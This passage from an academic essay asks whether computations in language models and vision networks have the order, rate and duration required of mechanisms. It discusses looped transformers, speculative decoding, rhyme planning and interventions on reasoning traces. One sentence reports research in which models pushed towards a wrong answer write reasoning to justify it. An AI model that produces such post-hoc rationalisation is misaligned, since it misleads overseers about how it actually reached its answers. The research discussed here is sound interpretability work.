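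Sun and colleagues found that most of their changes hurt performance on mathematical and abstract reasoning more than on tests of common sense. The same network can therefore produce one phenomenon that depends heavily on the order of its layers and another that hardly does. A mechanistic explanation of how it solves a word problem would have to specify more of that order than an explanation of how it picks a plausible ending to a story.

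The results don't carry over to every kind of model. *When Does Depth Help?* (2026) reports a similar experiment on a network that makes predictions from tables of data. Its average accuracy over 60 datasets fell from 0.806 to 0.650 when the layers were shuffled and to 0.682 when they were reversed. Reversal did slightly less harm than shuffling, whereas it did more in Llama2-7B. Training can also make a network tolerate changes in layer order. *Random Recursive Models* (2026) describes networks that apply a randomly chosen layer at every step, so that each layer learns to work at any point in the sequence.

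In *Library of Layers (LoL)*, Rahmani, McLeish and colleagues (2026) made the order of layers something researchers can control. They write that existing language models always run their layers in the same order. In their model, a small component called a router repeatedly selects the next layer from a shared library. With a library of layers A, B and C, the model might run A, C, A on one stretch of text and B, A, C on another.

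Researchers trained a model on sudoku puzzles with worked solutions that followed five different strategies. Only the router received the strategy label. After training, they removed the label and forced the model to take the typical route for a chosen strategy, and it followed that strategy almost every time. The same method worked for mazes, where the strategies differed only in the order they explored cells.

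Forcing the route is a direct intervention on organisation, and it changed how the model solved the problem. But it doesn't isolate order, because it also fixes which layers run, how often each one runs and how much each contributes.

Every run in these experiments had a dependency order. A shuffled model performs a different sequence of steps, but each step still depends on the result of the one before.

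### Van Gelder's argument about time

The philosopher Tim van Gelder argued in the 1990s that order is the only temporal feature a computational description provides. *Explaining the Behaviour of Springs, Pendulums, and Cognizers* (Wheeler, 1993) sets out the argument, which compares two ways of keeping a steam engine at a constant speed.

James Watt's governor has two hinged arms with metal balls on the ends, which spin with the engine's flywheel. When the engine speeds up, the arms swing outwards, and a linkage partly closes the steam valve. When it slows down, the arms drop and the valve opens. An imaginary computational governor does the same job in steps:

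1. Measure the speed of the flywheel.
2. Compare it with the desired speed.
3. If they differ, measure the steam pressure and calculate how far to turn the valve.
4. Turn the valve and start again.

These steps have to happen in the right order and fast enough for the engine. The description doesn't otherwise specify when each step happens or how long it takes. Van Gelder calls the timing "essentially arbitrary relative to that of any wider course of events". Watt's governor has no separate steps. Its arms move while the engine's speed is changing, and the equations describing it give the rate at which each quantity changes.

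Wheeler traces the difference to the Turing machine, the standard model of computation, whose steps have an order but no duration.

A forward pass resembles the computational governor, since y would be the same even if h1 took a millisecond to compute and h2 took an hour. Van Gelder's point about description therefore applies to neural networks of this kind, although he was arguing against the idea that the mind is a computer. He held that thinking is closely tied to events in the world as they happen, and that a theory which leaves timing to the hardware omits something essential.

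Daniel Weiskopf replies in *The Place of Time in Cognition* (2004) that the argument could rest on either of two claims. One is that a mind is in a different cognitive state at every instant, so that a theory with separate steps must miss infinitely many states. Weiskopf objects that although the brain changes physically at every instant, not every physical change has to be a cognitive one. When a computer circuit switches from 0 to 1, for example, its voltage passes through intermediate values that don't count as any state of the computation.

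The other claim is that timing matters to whether a creature succeeds. Weiskopf accepts this but thinks a computational model can account for timing if the modeller assumes how long each basic operation takes. For example, if each layer takes 2 milliseconds, 32 layers take 64. Critics object that the modeller can choose whatever figure fits the data. Weiskopf answers that scientists fit other parameters the same way and can check the figure against other tasks that use the same operations, or against what they know about neurons. He adds that Decision Field Theory, a model of decision-making that van Gelder held up as a leading example of the dynamical approach, also has a parameter for how long one comparison takes, fitted to data.

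Engineers can measure durations in an artificial network, rather than guess them, by timing the machine that runs it. But another machine running the same network would give different durations. Weiskopf's reply shows how to add durations to a computational description, but not that the description already contained them.

Some programs, such as those that control machinery, have to meet deadlines. Wheeler discusses these as a possible counterexample but argues that their complexity shows how badly time fits with digital computation. This answer is weak because complex programs can still meet their deadlines.

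Rates alone wouldn't make a description mechanistic. In *Representations and Cognitive Explanations*, Bechtel argues that some dynamical models explain behaviour by deriving it from a law, as in the older view of explanation that philosophers of mechanism wanted to replace. He considers them a useful complement to descriptions of parts. He also divides Watt's governor into the flywheel, the arms and the valve, which each work on different physical principles. The governor thus has parts and activities as well as rates, like the fruit fly's clock.

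Van Gelder's argument is a weaker objection to treating a forward pass as a mechanism than it first seems. On the demanding reading, an explanation must include timing only where timing affects the phenomenon. Timing doesn't affect the output y, so an explanation of y can leave it out. An explanation of how a governor keeps an engine steady must include timing, because a correction that arrives too late can make the engine's speed swing further from its target.

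### The number of layers as a duration

Researchers sometimes treat the number of layers as a substitute for time. An ordinary network applies the same number of layers to every input. A network defined by f(x) = f3(f2(f1(x))), for example, always applies f3. A simple sum and a difficult riddle both pass through all 32 layers of Llama2-7B. The input affects which units are active and where the attention heads attend, but not how many layers the network applies.

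The number of layers measures the longest chain of steps in which each step depends on the result of the one before. Extra cores can speed up the work within a layer, but they can't start a layer before its input exists, so a model's response time is roughly proportional to its number of layers. *The Impact of Depth on Compositional Generalization in Transformer Language Models* (2023) cites this in recommending shallower models. In its experiments, the benefit of extra layers diminished rapidly when the number of parameters was held constant.

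The layer count is a flawed measure of how long a particular computation lasts, however. It is the same for every input, so it can't explain why one input would take longer than another. It also depends on what engineers call a layer. Lad and colleagues point out that GPT-2 runs each layer's attention step before its feed-forward step, whereas Pythia runs the two in parallel. A 24-layer GPT-2 model therefore has 48 sequential steps, while a 24-layer Pythia model has 24.

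*Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (2025) reports that layers in the second half of a model contribute much less to the residual stream than those in the first half, and that skipping them has much less effect on later computations. The study found no evidence that models use more of their depth on questions that require more steps of reasoning. *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* (2025) found the same underuse of depth across model sizes, training methods and levels of difficulty. These results are compatible with the finding that performance on maths problems is sensitive to the order of the layers, because a chain of steps can depend on its order without becoming longer for harder problems.

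The 2025 study of depth also matched the layers of a shallow model with those of a deeper one. The best matches were at the same relative depth, so layer 12 of 24 would correspond to layer 24 of 48. If deeper models spread similar computation over more layers, as the study concludes, a layer's number alone doesn't show how far the computation has progressed.

The amount by which each layer changes the stream is a rate per layer. Converting it to a rate per second requires the time each layer takes, which depends on the machine running the network. The later comparisons between layers and human response times must either include this conversion or be made without it.

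### Early exit and looped networks

A network can apply more steps to some inputs than to others. With *early exit*, it stops at an intermediate layer once its prediction seems good enough. The layers that do run keep their usual order. Standard transformers normally need special training or an extra output stage at every layer to exit early.

A *looped network* runs the same block of layers repeatedly. It is recurrent by the definition used so far, because the block's output is fed back in as its input. In the simplest version, every token goes through the same number of loops (*LT2*, 2026), much as in the GLM-5.4 model described earlier. A method called adaptive computation time lets the number of loops differ between tokens in the same text, and for the same token in different texts.

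Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, trained a looped language model with 3.5 billion parameters. It has two layers at the start, a block of four in the middle and two at the end. The early layers convert the text into a set of vectors, e. The block then updates a state, s, which starts out random:

s_i = R(e, s_(i−1)), for i from 1 to r

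R is the block of four layers that loops, and r is the number of loops. The model has only eight distinct layers, but because R repeats, a forward pass applies 2 + 4r + 2 layers in total. That is 8 with one loop, 36 with eight and 132 with 32. During training, the researchers varied r at random around an average of about 32.

The number of loops made a large difference to some answers. The trained model solved none of a set of maths word problems with one loop, but between 35% and 42% with 32 loops, depending on how strict the marking was. On a test of common sense, it came close to its best score after eight loops. On a set of science questions, it stopped improving after 8 to 12 loops with no worked examples, after about 20 with one example, and after about 32 with 25 to 50 examples.

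Geiping and colleagues also let the model stop looping by itself. After each loop, they compared its probabilities for the next token with those from the previous loop, using a standard measure of the difference between distributions. If the difference was below 0.0005, the model stopped and produced the token. With only two possible tokens, a change from 90% to 91% for the likelier one measures about 0.0006, so the model would continue, while a change from 91% to 91.2% would stop it. This rule barely affected the model's score in a test of conversation, which was 5.56 with the rule and 5.63 without it.

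Under this rule, the number of steps depends on the input. On average, the model used 3.5 more loops on questions about moral scenarios than on high-school mathematics, even though maths word problems had needed more loops than common-sense questions in the test scores. The rule stops the model when its prediction of the next token stops changing, which need not be when its final answers stop improving, so the number of loops is a poor guide to how difficult a question is.

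It also partly reflects the model's training. *Loop-Count Schedules in Looped Transformers* (2026) cites evidence that looped models stop benefiting from extra loops once they reach about the average number of loops used in training. The paper also describes Ouro, a family of models that learn during training how much depth to give each input.

Running more loops can make a model less accurate. *Scaling to Tens of Thousands of Test-Time Iterations with Loop-Native Attention Residuals* (2026) describes "latent overthinking", in which later loops overwrite useful results. A model can reach the right answer after a certain number of loops and then give a wrong one if it continues.

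In such a model, the number of loops is part of the explanation for the answer. Someone who knew everything about the block and its connections, but not how many times the block runs, couldn't predict whether the model would solve a given word problem.

### Which requirements a single pass meets

A forward pass has order more clearly than it has rate or duration. Any machine that computes the network's intermediate values must compute each one after the values it depends on, and interventions before and after a step can reveal this order. The equations fix the order, so a researcher can work it out without knowing anything about the chip.

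Every run has a duration, which is enough for the permissive reading. The network itself determines only the number of steps, not how long they take. In an ordinary network the design fixes this number, but in a looped network it can vary with the input and change the output, so the demanding reading requires an explanation to include it. *LoopCoder-v2* (2026) notes that each loop adds another full pass through the shared block, so the waiting time grows with the number of loops. The time each loop takes depends on the machine.

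The network itself provides even less basis for a rate. A machine runs it at some speed, but a slower machine would produce the same answer, whether the network is ordinary or looped with the stopping rule above. That rule compares one loop with the next, however long each takes.

Speed would matter if an engineer replaced the rule with a deadline of 100 milliseconds. A chip that needed 4 milliseconds per loop would complete 25 loops, and one that needed 20 milliseconds would complete five. On a maths problem, that difference could determine whether the answer was right. The chip's speed would then belong in an explanation of the answer, just as the rate at which PER breaks down belongs in an explanation of the fly's 24-hour rhythm.

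## Order and feedback when text is generated token by token

A forward pass ends in a list of probabilities, so a language model needs a series of passes to produce a sentence. The model usually doesn't process the words of a prompt in the order they appear on the page, but it does process the words of its reply in order, with one important exception.

### Prompt tokens and generated tokens

Suppose a model with three layers receives the prompt "The cat sat on", in which each word is one token. The program picks "the" as the next token and then "mat".

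| Step | What the machine computes | What it needs first |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Layer 1 for "The", "cat", "sat" and "on" | The four prompt tokens |
| 2 | Layer 2 for the same four | The results of step 1 |
| 3 | Layer 3 for the same four, after which the program picks "the" | The results of step 2 |
| 4 | Layer 1 for "the" | The token "the" and the four prompt tokens |
| 5 | Layer 2 for "the" | The results of steps 1 and 4 |
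| 6 | Layer 3 for "the", after which the program picks "mat" | The results of steps 2 and 5 |

All four prompt tokens are available from the start, so the machine can compute the layer-1 vectors for "The" and "on" in the same step, even though "The" comes first in the sentence. It also finishes layer 1 for "on" before it starts layer 2 for "The".

The order of the tokens in the prompt still affects the result, since "cat" can influence "on" but "on" can't influence "cat". This order resembles spatial organisation, such as the closeness of two neurons at a synapse, more than temporal organisation, because a token's place in the prompt determines which tokens it can affect but not when the network processes it.

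Unlike prompt tokens, generated tokens must be processed one after another. Step 4 can't start until the program has picked "the", and the program can't pick it until step 3 has finished. The two generated tokens therefore take six successive layer steps. A longer prompt would add work to the first three steps without necessarily adding any steps, whereas every further generated token adds three. A model with 32 layers needs 6,400 successive layer steps to produce a reply of 200 tokens.

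Whether a word's place in the order is temporal depends on how the word got into the text. If a user types "The cat sat on the" as the prompt, the model processes all five tokens together in three steps and then assigns probabilities to the sixth. It would assign the same probabilities if it had generated the five tokens one at a time, so two different temporal orders can lead to the same result.

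### The key-value cache

In step 4, the attention heads in layer 1 compare the query for "the" with the keys of the four prompt tokens and then combine their values. The machine computed those keys and values in step 1. It can either keep them in the key-value cache or recompute them.

Both methods give the same result, apart from rounding differences, because a token can't attend to anything after it. The layer-1 vector for "cat" depends only on "The" and "cat", and adding a fifth token to the text changes neither. The layer-2 vector for "cat" depends only on the layer-1 vectors of those two tokens, and the same pattern holds in every later layer.

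If we count one token at one layer as one unit of work, the first pass takes 12 units. The second pass takes three more with a cache or 15 more without one, so the cache reduces the total from 27 units to 15. The number of successive steps is six with or without the cache.

A researcher can tell the two methods apart with an intervention, such as changing a stored value for "cat" after step 3. A machine with a cache will use the changed value in the next pass, but a machine that recomputes everything will replace it with the original. Both machines compute the same function in the same dependency order, but the work done on the prompt remains a cause of later passes only in the machine with a cache.

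### What the last layer can pass to the first

When an attention head in layer 3 processes "the", it can use what layer 2 computed for "on". A head in layer 1 can't, because layer 1 receives only the tokens and their positions. Layer 3 is the last layer, so no attention head can use what it computed for "on". It can influence the rest of the reply only through the token that the program picks.

GPT-2 has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. Picking one of them conveys at most log2(50,257), or about 15.6 bits. A vector of 512 numbers stored at 16 bits each takes up 8,192 bits, over 500 times as much. The looped model described earlier feeds its whole vector back to the start of the block, so the 15.6-bit limit doesn't apply to its loops.

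For example, suppose the last layer gives "fish" a probability of 0.70, and a researcher edits that layer's vector to raise the probability to 0.99. If the program picks "fish" in both cases, everything after that will be the same, because no later computation has access to the difference.

The limit applies to each token, so a reply of 200 tokens could convey up to about 3,100 bits in this way. This is one reason writing out intermediate steps can help a model. A result that only the late layers could compute becomes available to the first layer once it is part of the text.

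### Drafting tokens before checking them

*SpecHub* (2024) describes generation as "intrinsically serial", but engineers can partly avoid this with *speculative decoding*. A small, fast model guesses several tokens ahead, and the large model checks the guesses together. *Meet the Future Halfway* (2026) sets out the usual rules:

1. The small model drafts several tokens.
2. The large model processes the whole draft in one pass and computes its own probabilities at each position.
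3. The program goes through the draft from left to right. It accepts each token with probability min(1, p/q), where p is the large model's probability for that token and q is the small model's.
4. At the first rejection, it discards the rest of the draft. It draws a replacement from the tokens to which the large model gave a higher probability than the small one did, in proportion to p − q.
5. If it accepts the whole draft, it draws one more token from the large model's probabilities.

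Suppose the large model gives "the" a probability of 0.6 and "a" 0.4, while the small model gives them 0.8 and 0.2. The small model drafts "the" 80% of the time, and the program accepts it with probability 0.6/0.8, or 0.75, so "the" appears 60% of the time. The small model drafts "a" 20% of the time, and the program always accepts it. In the remaining 20% of cases, the program rejects "the" and replaces it with "a". In total, "a" appears 40% of the time, so both words appear exactly as often as they would if the large model generated the text alone.

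According to *LoopSpec* (2026), Leviathan and colleagues proved in 2023 that this works for any valid draft probabilities. A poor small model makes generation slower but doesn't change the output distribution. The guarantee assumes exact arithmetic, so rounding can still cause small differences. It also depends on the replacement rule. *Self-Speculation for Faster Reasoning Models* (2026) mentions a widely used shortcut that draws the replacement directly from the large model's probabilities. In the example, that shortcut would raise the share of "the" from 60% to 72%.

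Suppose the small model drafts "the mat" after "The cat sat on". The large model can run all six tokens through its three layers together, so it processes "mat" before the program has accepted "the". If the program accepts both drafted tokens, the large model has done in three layer steps what previously took six, and the program can also draw a seventh token.

This changes the physical order of the large model's work, but some ordering remains. The small model usually still drafts its tokens one at a time, and the program still accepts them from left to right. The large model's probability for "mat" still depends on "the" and is useless if the program rejects "the". A model must have a token before it can compute what follows, but that token can be a guess. *Lossless but Not Free* (2026) reports that the acceptance rate is lower for tokens later in a draft, which limits how many tokens are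 worth drafting ahead.

Whether the small model is part of the mechanism depends on the phenomenon being explained. The small model does not affect how often "a" appears over many runs, so an explanation of that frequency can leave it out. It does affect how quickly the reply appears, and it can also affect a particular reply, because if it had drafted "a" instead of "the", the program would have accepted "a".

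### One mechanism with a cycle, or many runs of one mechanism

We can describe generation as a series of separate runs, each starting with a text and ending with probabilities for the next token. We can also describe it as one looping mechanism that starts with the prompt and ends when the reply is complete.

The 2000 definition allows both. Machamer and colleagues write that set-up conditions "may be the result of prior processes" which scientists idealise into a static starting point. The text "The cat sat on the" and the contents of the cache can therefore be the set-up for a second run, even though the first run produced part of it. Machamer and colleagues also allow the stages of a mechanism to form cycles. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that the same entity can appear at several stages, doing the same thing or something different, as each layer does here.

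A list of probabilities is a reasonable termination condition for one pass. For a whole reply, the marker a model produces when the reply is finished is a better condition. A limit of 200 tokens would be less natural, because it can stop the process in the middle of a word.

Some phenomena depend on the cycle of appending a token and running the model again. In the A B C A example, an induction head favours B as the next token. If the program always appends the favoured token, the head will next favour C, then A, then B, and the text will repeat every three tokens. A single pass can't produce this repetition because it adds only one token. Bechtel (2011), in *Mechanism and Biological Explanation*, argues that an account of mechanisms as sequences of operations can't explain how living things maintain themselves, which depends on cycles and feedback. The repeating text is a much simpler case,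 but its explanation also has to include the cycle.

The length of the fruit fly clock's cycle depends on the rates of its underlying processes, but the text's cycle is three tokens long on any machine. The chip affects only how many seconds the cycle takes.

A description of the cycle must also include the program that draws each token and adds it to the text. Without that program, the description has a gap between the end of one pass and the start of the next, so it lacks productive continuity. Ayonrinde and Jaburi's requirement that explanations concern the model, not the system around it, would therefore exclude part of the mechanism that generates a reply.

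Random sampling raises a problem about regularity. Suppose the most likely token has a probability of 0.70 at each of ten steps. The program will pick it at all ten steps in only about 3% of runs, so the same prompt will rarely produce the same ten tokens. If "regular" meant producing the same result each time, generation would fail the requirement.

However, Machamer and colleagues locate regularity in "the typical way that the mechanism runs from beginning to end". In every run, the program computes probabilities, draws a token and appends it, whichever token that is. Software also usually draws its random numbers from a procedure that gives the same numbers whenever it starts from the same value. If we count that value as part of the set-up, the tokens are regular too, apart from the effects of rounding. We need to know which number the program drew to explain why one reply contains "memories"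 instead of "fish", but not to explain why "fish" is more common.

A pass is a mechanism for producing probabilities and also a stage in a larger mechanism for producing a reply, so text generation can be described as both one mechanism and many.

### Rhymes chosen before the line

If what happens at one token helps determine what the model produces many tokens later, we have a further reason to treat the reply as a single process. The best-known evidence comes from poetry. In 2025 Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the model continued, "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Their attribution graph contained features for "rabbit" that were active at the line break, before the model began the second line.

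Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) report in *What's the Plan?* that when the Anthropic researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model could produce "His hunger was a powerful habit", so the features affected the words leading up to the rhyme as well as the rhyme itself. Jacopin (2026) reports in *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?* that, in the same study, injecting a feature for a chosen word made the word appear in the line in 70% of 25 poems, but the researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. Interventions worked only at the line break.

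The token at the line break can't carry the plan, because it is the same token whatever the rhyme. The plan has to be in the vectors that the middle layers compute there, which attention makes available to later tokens. The limit of 15.6 bits therefore doesn't apply to it. The machine forms the plan once and keeps it if it has a key-value cache, and otherwise forms it again in every pass.

Later studies distinguish *forward planning*, in which an early representation causes a later word, from *backward planning*, in which it also shapes the words in between. Maar and colleagues tested both in 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They wrote prompts for ten families of rhymes and calculated each family's average activation at the end of the first line. They then added 1.5 times the difference between two families' averages to the vector of a single token. Except in a few of the models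 that were worst at rhyming, this produced the new rhyme about as often as the unaltered model produced the correct one.

For example, one model followed a line ending in "wing" with "Soaring above where true joy will sing". When the researchers steered it towards rhymes with "light", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light". To test whether the earlier words in the second line helped produce the rhyme, the researchers deleted the first line and the final word and had the models fill in the ending. All the models supplied the intended rhyme more often than chance, and about as often for steered lines as for unsteered ones.

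Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, found less backward planning in Qwen-3 models with up to 14 billion parameters. In the larger models, changing the rhyme features at the end of the first line produced the new rhyme about 40% of the time. But a steered model was no more likely to reach the new rhyme from the words it had produced under steering than from the original words. This test left the first line in place and continued to steer the model, which may have hidden a small contribution from the words in between. The test by Maar and colleagues better isolates the effect of those words, so some backward planning seems likely even in fairly small models, though it may be weak.

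The plan's location also varies. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) used probing to predict the rhyming word from activations at the line break, on average about eight tokens before the word itself. Probing worked better in larger models, but it can't show whether a model uses the information.

Ma and Rui therefore also patched in activations from a poem with a different rhyme. In Gemma-3-27B, patching at the line break changed the rhyme in up to 63% of samples, although with only five pairs of prompts the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 48% to 78%. Five attention heads accounted for about 90% of the effect. In Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, patching had almost no effect at the line break but did have an effect at the last word of the first line. Jacopin likewise reports that the line break has no causal role in two smaller models, where the intervention worked only at the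 last token before the rhyme.

These results suggest two different processes. Claude 3.5 Haiku seems to select candidate words at the line break and then write a line that leads to one of them. Many other models may just keep the sound of the first line's last word available until the rhyme is due. In the Qwen-3 models, Hanna and Ameisen found features that become active near the end of the second line and direct attention back to the end of the first. Both processes span several tokens, but only the first involves choosing a word before the line begins.

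A language model's representation of a later word can help cause an earlier one, so the causal order can be the reverse of the word order. Hanna and Ameisen gave models of several sizes sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is", where the next word should be "an" because "accountant" will follow. The largest model produced "an" in over 80% of the cases that called for it, while the smallest two always produced "a". Features for "accountant" were active before the article appeared, and disabling them made "an" less likely.

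### Interventions on written reasoning

Many models now write long passages of reasoning before they answer. In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) tested which sentences in these passages affect the outcome. They used a 48-layer model, DeepSeek R1-Distill Qwen-14B, and ten hard maths problems that it solved between 25% and 75% of the time. For each problem they collected one correct and one incorrect solution. The 20 solutions averaged 144 sentences and 4,208 tokens, so generating one took an average of about 202,000 successive layer steps, compared with 48 in a single pass.

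Their main method was to have the model continue the text 100 times from just before a sentence and 100 times from just after it, then compare the final answers. If 30 continuations were correct without the original sentence and 80 were correct with it, the sentence would matter a great deal. The model often replaced the sentence with one that meant the same, which would make the comparison uninformative, so they counted only replacements with a different meaning.

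Sentences that set out a plan or expressed doubt about an earlier step influenced the answer more than sentences that recalled facts or carried out calculations. Calculations mattered most under an older method, which interrupts the model after each sentence and makes it answer immediately. That method can miss an early sentence whose effect depends on later steps. For example, a plan may make a calculation almost inevitable, but the answer won't improve until the model has written the calculation out.

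One problem was to find how many binary digits are needed to write the base-16 number 66666. The model first calculated that five digits at four bits each make 20 bits. The correct answer is 19, because the first digit, 6, is 110 in binary and needs only three bits. In the thirteenth sentence, the model began converting the number to decimal instead, and the proportion of continuations that reached the correct answer rose sharply. Forcing the model to answer immediately at that point showed no such improvement, because it had not yet done the conversion.

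To test the direct influence of one sentence on another, the researchers also left the text unchanged but blocked all attention to one sentence at a time, and measured how much the probabilities of later tokens shifted. The results agreed with those of the first method in 19 of the 20 solutions, but only weakly, with an average correlation of 0.20, or 0.34 for sentences fewer than five apart. Bogdan and colleagues consider these correlations substantial because the methods measure partly different things. They acknowledge that blocking attention puts the model in an unnatural situation, and that their analysis doesn't fully deal with sentences that could each have led to the same result alone.

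Later work offers limited support. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026), which looks for ways to make a model's reasoning less useful for training other models, also found that many influential sentences were about planning or reflection. But it measured influence by how much attention a sentence received, a method it took from Bogdan and colleagues, so it isn't an independent test of what the sentences cause.

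Other evidence suggests that written reasoning sometimes contributes little to the answer. *Answer-Centric or Reasoning-Driven?* (2025) reports that models given worked solutions relied much more on the final answer than on the steps leading to it. Those models were given the reasoning in the prompt and did not generate it token by token. Maar and colleagues cite research closer to the present case, in which models pushed towards a wrong answer often wrote reasoning to justify it. In such cases the answer influences the reasoning written before it, as "accountant" influences "an".

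Bogdan and colleagues chose problems with uncertain outcomes and analysed only the sentences before the point where over 98% of continuations gave the same answer. After that point the model kept producing sentences that each depended on the earlier ones, but replacing one would hardly ever have changed the answer.

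## Feed-forward models of vision and the time course of the brain

To explain how a brain recognises objects, a feed-forward network must meet the model-to-mechanism mapping requirement, or 3M, from Kaplan and Craver's *The Explanatory Force of Dynamical and Mathematical Models in Neuroscience* (2011). The network's variables and dependencies must correspond to the parts, activities, organisation and causal relations of the brain's mechanism. The requirement doesn't mention time, but the order, rate and duration of activities are part of a biological mechanism's organisation. Suppose a cell in the visual cortex fires when a picture appears and again 50 milliseconds later, when signals return from another area. If the second burst helps a monkey tell a bear from a dog, a model that gives the cell a single value has nothing that corresponds to that burst. The model may still classify the picture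 correctly, but it omits one of the causes of the monkey's success. Craver and Kaplan's view of abstraction allows the model to leave out the second burst if it makes no difference. Whether a feed-forward network satisfies 3M therefore depends partly on whether the timing of neural activity contributes to recognition.

Most of the evidence concerns *core object recognition*. *The Quest for an Integrated Set of Neural Mechanisms Underlying Object Recognition* (Kar and DiCarlo, 2023) limits this to objects near the centre of gaze that the viewer sees for less than 200 milliseconds, about as long as the eyes rest on one spot in natural viewing. The brain does this mainly in the *ventral stream*, a chain of areas that runs from V1, at the back of the brain, through V2 and V4 to the inferior temporal cortex (IT). Signals travel forwards along the chain, back to earlier areas, and between neurons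 in the same area. Standard image networks have only the forward connections.

### A model that runs and maps like another animal

In *Explanatory models in neuroscience*, Cao and Yamins (2021) argue that some feed-forward networks are nevertheless mechanistic models of the ventral stream. They add two conditions to 3M and call the result 3M++.

The first criterion is that the model must run. It has to take new inputs of the kind the animal receives and produce the behaviour that needs explaining. A diagram with one box for each brain area would fail, because it can't classify a photograph. Requiring new inputs also excludes models that only summarise data already collected.

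The second condition concerns the mapping between the model and the brain. Two monkeys' IT neurons don't match one to one, so neuroscientists often predict each neuron in one monkey from a weighted sum of neurons in the other. For example, the response of a neuron in monkey B to any picture might be roughly 0.7 times the response of one neuron in monkey A plus 0.3 times the response of another. Cao and Yamins propose using the same kind of mapping between a model and a monkey, and comparing its accuracy with how well one monkey's neurons predict another's.

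This condition excludes some models that predict behaviour well. In theory, a network with one enormous hidden layer can approximate whatever a deep network does, but it has no sequence of stages to match with successive brain areas. Cao and Yamins also reject a seven-layer network that other researchers trained to imitate the electrical behaviour of a single neuron. It predicts the neuron's output accurately, but its layers don't correspond to anything inside the cell.

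Their positive case rests on networks that learned to sort photographs into 1,000 categories without training on brain data. The early layers predict responses in V1 best, the intermediate layers V4, and the late layers IT. The networks also predict IT responses better than an idealised model that always gives the correct category, so accurate categorisation alone doesn't explain their success.

The networks explained about half of the variance in IT responses across pictures. Differences between animals limit the share a model can explain to less than 100%. Cao and Yamins correct for this using an unpublished estimate that responses in different monkeys correlate at about 0.8, and they get about 87%. This looks too high. Half the variance corresponds to a correlation of about 0.7, and dividing 0.7 by 0.8 and squaring the result gives about 77%, though the match is good but imperfect on either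 figure.

The stages of these networks follow the same order as the stages of visual processing in the brain. In *Deep Neural Networks predict Hierarchical Spatio-temporal Cortical Dynamics*, Cichy, Khosla and colleagues (2016) compared a network with recordings of when and where human brain activity occurred, and found that the network captured the stages of visual processing in both time and space. The match depended on training the network to categorise real-world images.

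The feed-forward networks have nothing that corresponds to rate or duration within a stage, because each unit takes one value per picture. Cao and Yamins accepted that models would probably need feedback and recurrent connections to match the brain perfectly, but considered such additions "largely not yet necessary" for explaining rapid categorisation.

### Two objections that do not depend on timing

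In 2024 a philosopher of science argued that convolutional networks, the type of image network Cao and Yamins defend, explain neither how the brain actually recognises objects nor how it possibly could.

The argument against "how-actually" explanation concerns *representational similarity analysis*, a common way to compare networks with brains. Researchers tabulate how differently a brain area responds to each pair of pictures, make a second table for a layer of the network, and check how well the two tables agree. This avoids having to match neurons with units, but researchers must still choose a measure of difference.

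The choice of measure can change whether two responses count as different. Suppose three neurons respond to a cat with activity levels of 1, 2 and 3, and to a dog with 2, 4 and 6. Correlation shows no difference between the responses, because the pattern is the same, but the Euclidean (straight-line) distance between them is about 3.7. The overall strength of a response therefore counts as relevant to what it represents only if researchers use Euclidean distance. On the philosopher's view, this means the two measures pick out different types of mechanism. Researchers rarely test which kind of difference the brain uses to recognise objects, so a match between tables doesn't establish which mechanism the brain and the network share.

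Brain-imaging research on faces turned at different angles illustrates the problem. One hypothesis was that neurons in a face-selective area each prefer a single view, and another was that they respond alike to mirror-image views, such as a face turned 45 degrees left or right. Results from the correlation measure supported the first hypothesis, but the Euclidean measure did not distinguish between the two. Two systems can also produce similar tables by using different information. For example, people rely mainly on shape and convolutional networks often rely on texture, but objects with similar shapes often have similar textures.

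The philosopher argues that convolutional networks are too idealised to provide a "how-possibly" explanation. Such an explanation can have little evidence behind it, but it should narrow the search for the real mechanism. Thomas Schelling's model of residential segregation did this by showing that people's preference not to be in a minority could be enough to divide a city. Convolutional networks have from eight to 200 layers, and engineers choose many of their features for performance rather than biological realism. The philosopher concludes that they provide too little information about how neurons might represent objects to guide the search.

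Neither argument depends on timing. The absence of recurrent connections appears only as one example of poor realism, and a recurrent network that matched the brain at every millisecond would raise the same doubts about similarity measures. The first argument also doesn't address much of Cao and Yamins's evidence, because they rely mainly on predicting neurons' responses directly. The second seems too strong, since experiments on timing can narrow the search by favouring one class of network over another.

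### Pictures that take longer to recognise

In 2019 neuroscientists at MIT reported a search for pictures that monkeys recognise easily but a feed-forward network doesn't. They showed two macaques 1,320 pictures of ten kinds of object for 100 milliseconds each. After each picture, the monkey chose which of two objects it had seen. The researchers gave the same task to AlexNet, an eight-layer network. They selected 266 "challenge" pictures, on which the monkeys did much better than AlexNet, and 149 "control" pictures, on which both did about equally well.

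They also recorded from 424 sites in the monkeys' IT. They trained simple classifiers to identify the object from each 10 milliseconds of activity, and noted when the classifiers became as accurate as the monkeys. The median time was 115 milliseconds after the picture appeared for control pictures, and 145 milliseconds for challenge pictures.

IT neurons began responding to both sets at practically the same time, so the extra 30 milliseconds didn't come from a late start. The delay was 28 milliseconds when the monkeys simply looked at the pictures, so it didn't depend on the task either. When the researchers equalised properties such as contrast, a delay of about 24 milliseconds remained. Signals are thought to take 10 to 15 milliseconds to pass from one stage of the ventral stream to the next, so 30 milliseconds is enough time for at least two more stages of processing.

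The researchers then used AlexNet's activations to predict the responses in IT. AlexNet explained about 44% of the variance that any model could explain between 90 and 110 milliseconds, but less than 20% between 150 and 200 milliseconds. AlexNet produces one set of activations per picture, whereas the response in IT keeps changing.

In a further experiment, a meaningless pattern replaced each picture after 34 to 267 milliseconds. Researchers think such a *mask* disrupts recurrent processing while sparing most of the first forward sweep. With short viewing times, the monkeys did worse on the challenge pictures than on the control pictures, but at 267 milliseconds the difference disappeared. Masking is closer to an intervention than recording is, but it changes what the animal sees and doesn't disable any particular connection.

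These results make time relevant in the way 3M requires. Under the same viewing conditions, some pictures need more processing than others, and the late activity contains the answer. But the results don't establish which connections do the extra processing. The MIT researchers said it could be feedback from later to earlier visual areas, signals from outside the ventral stream, or connections within IT itself.

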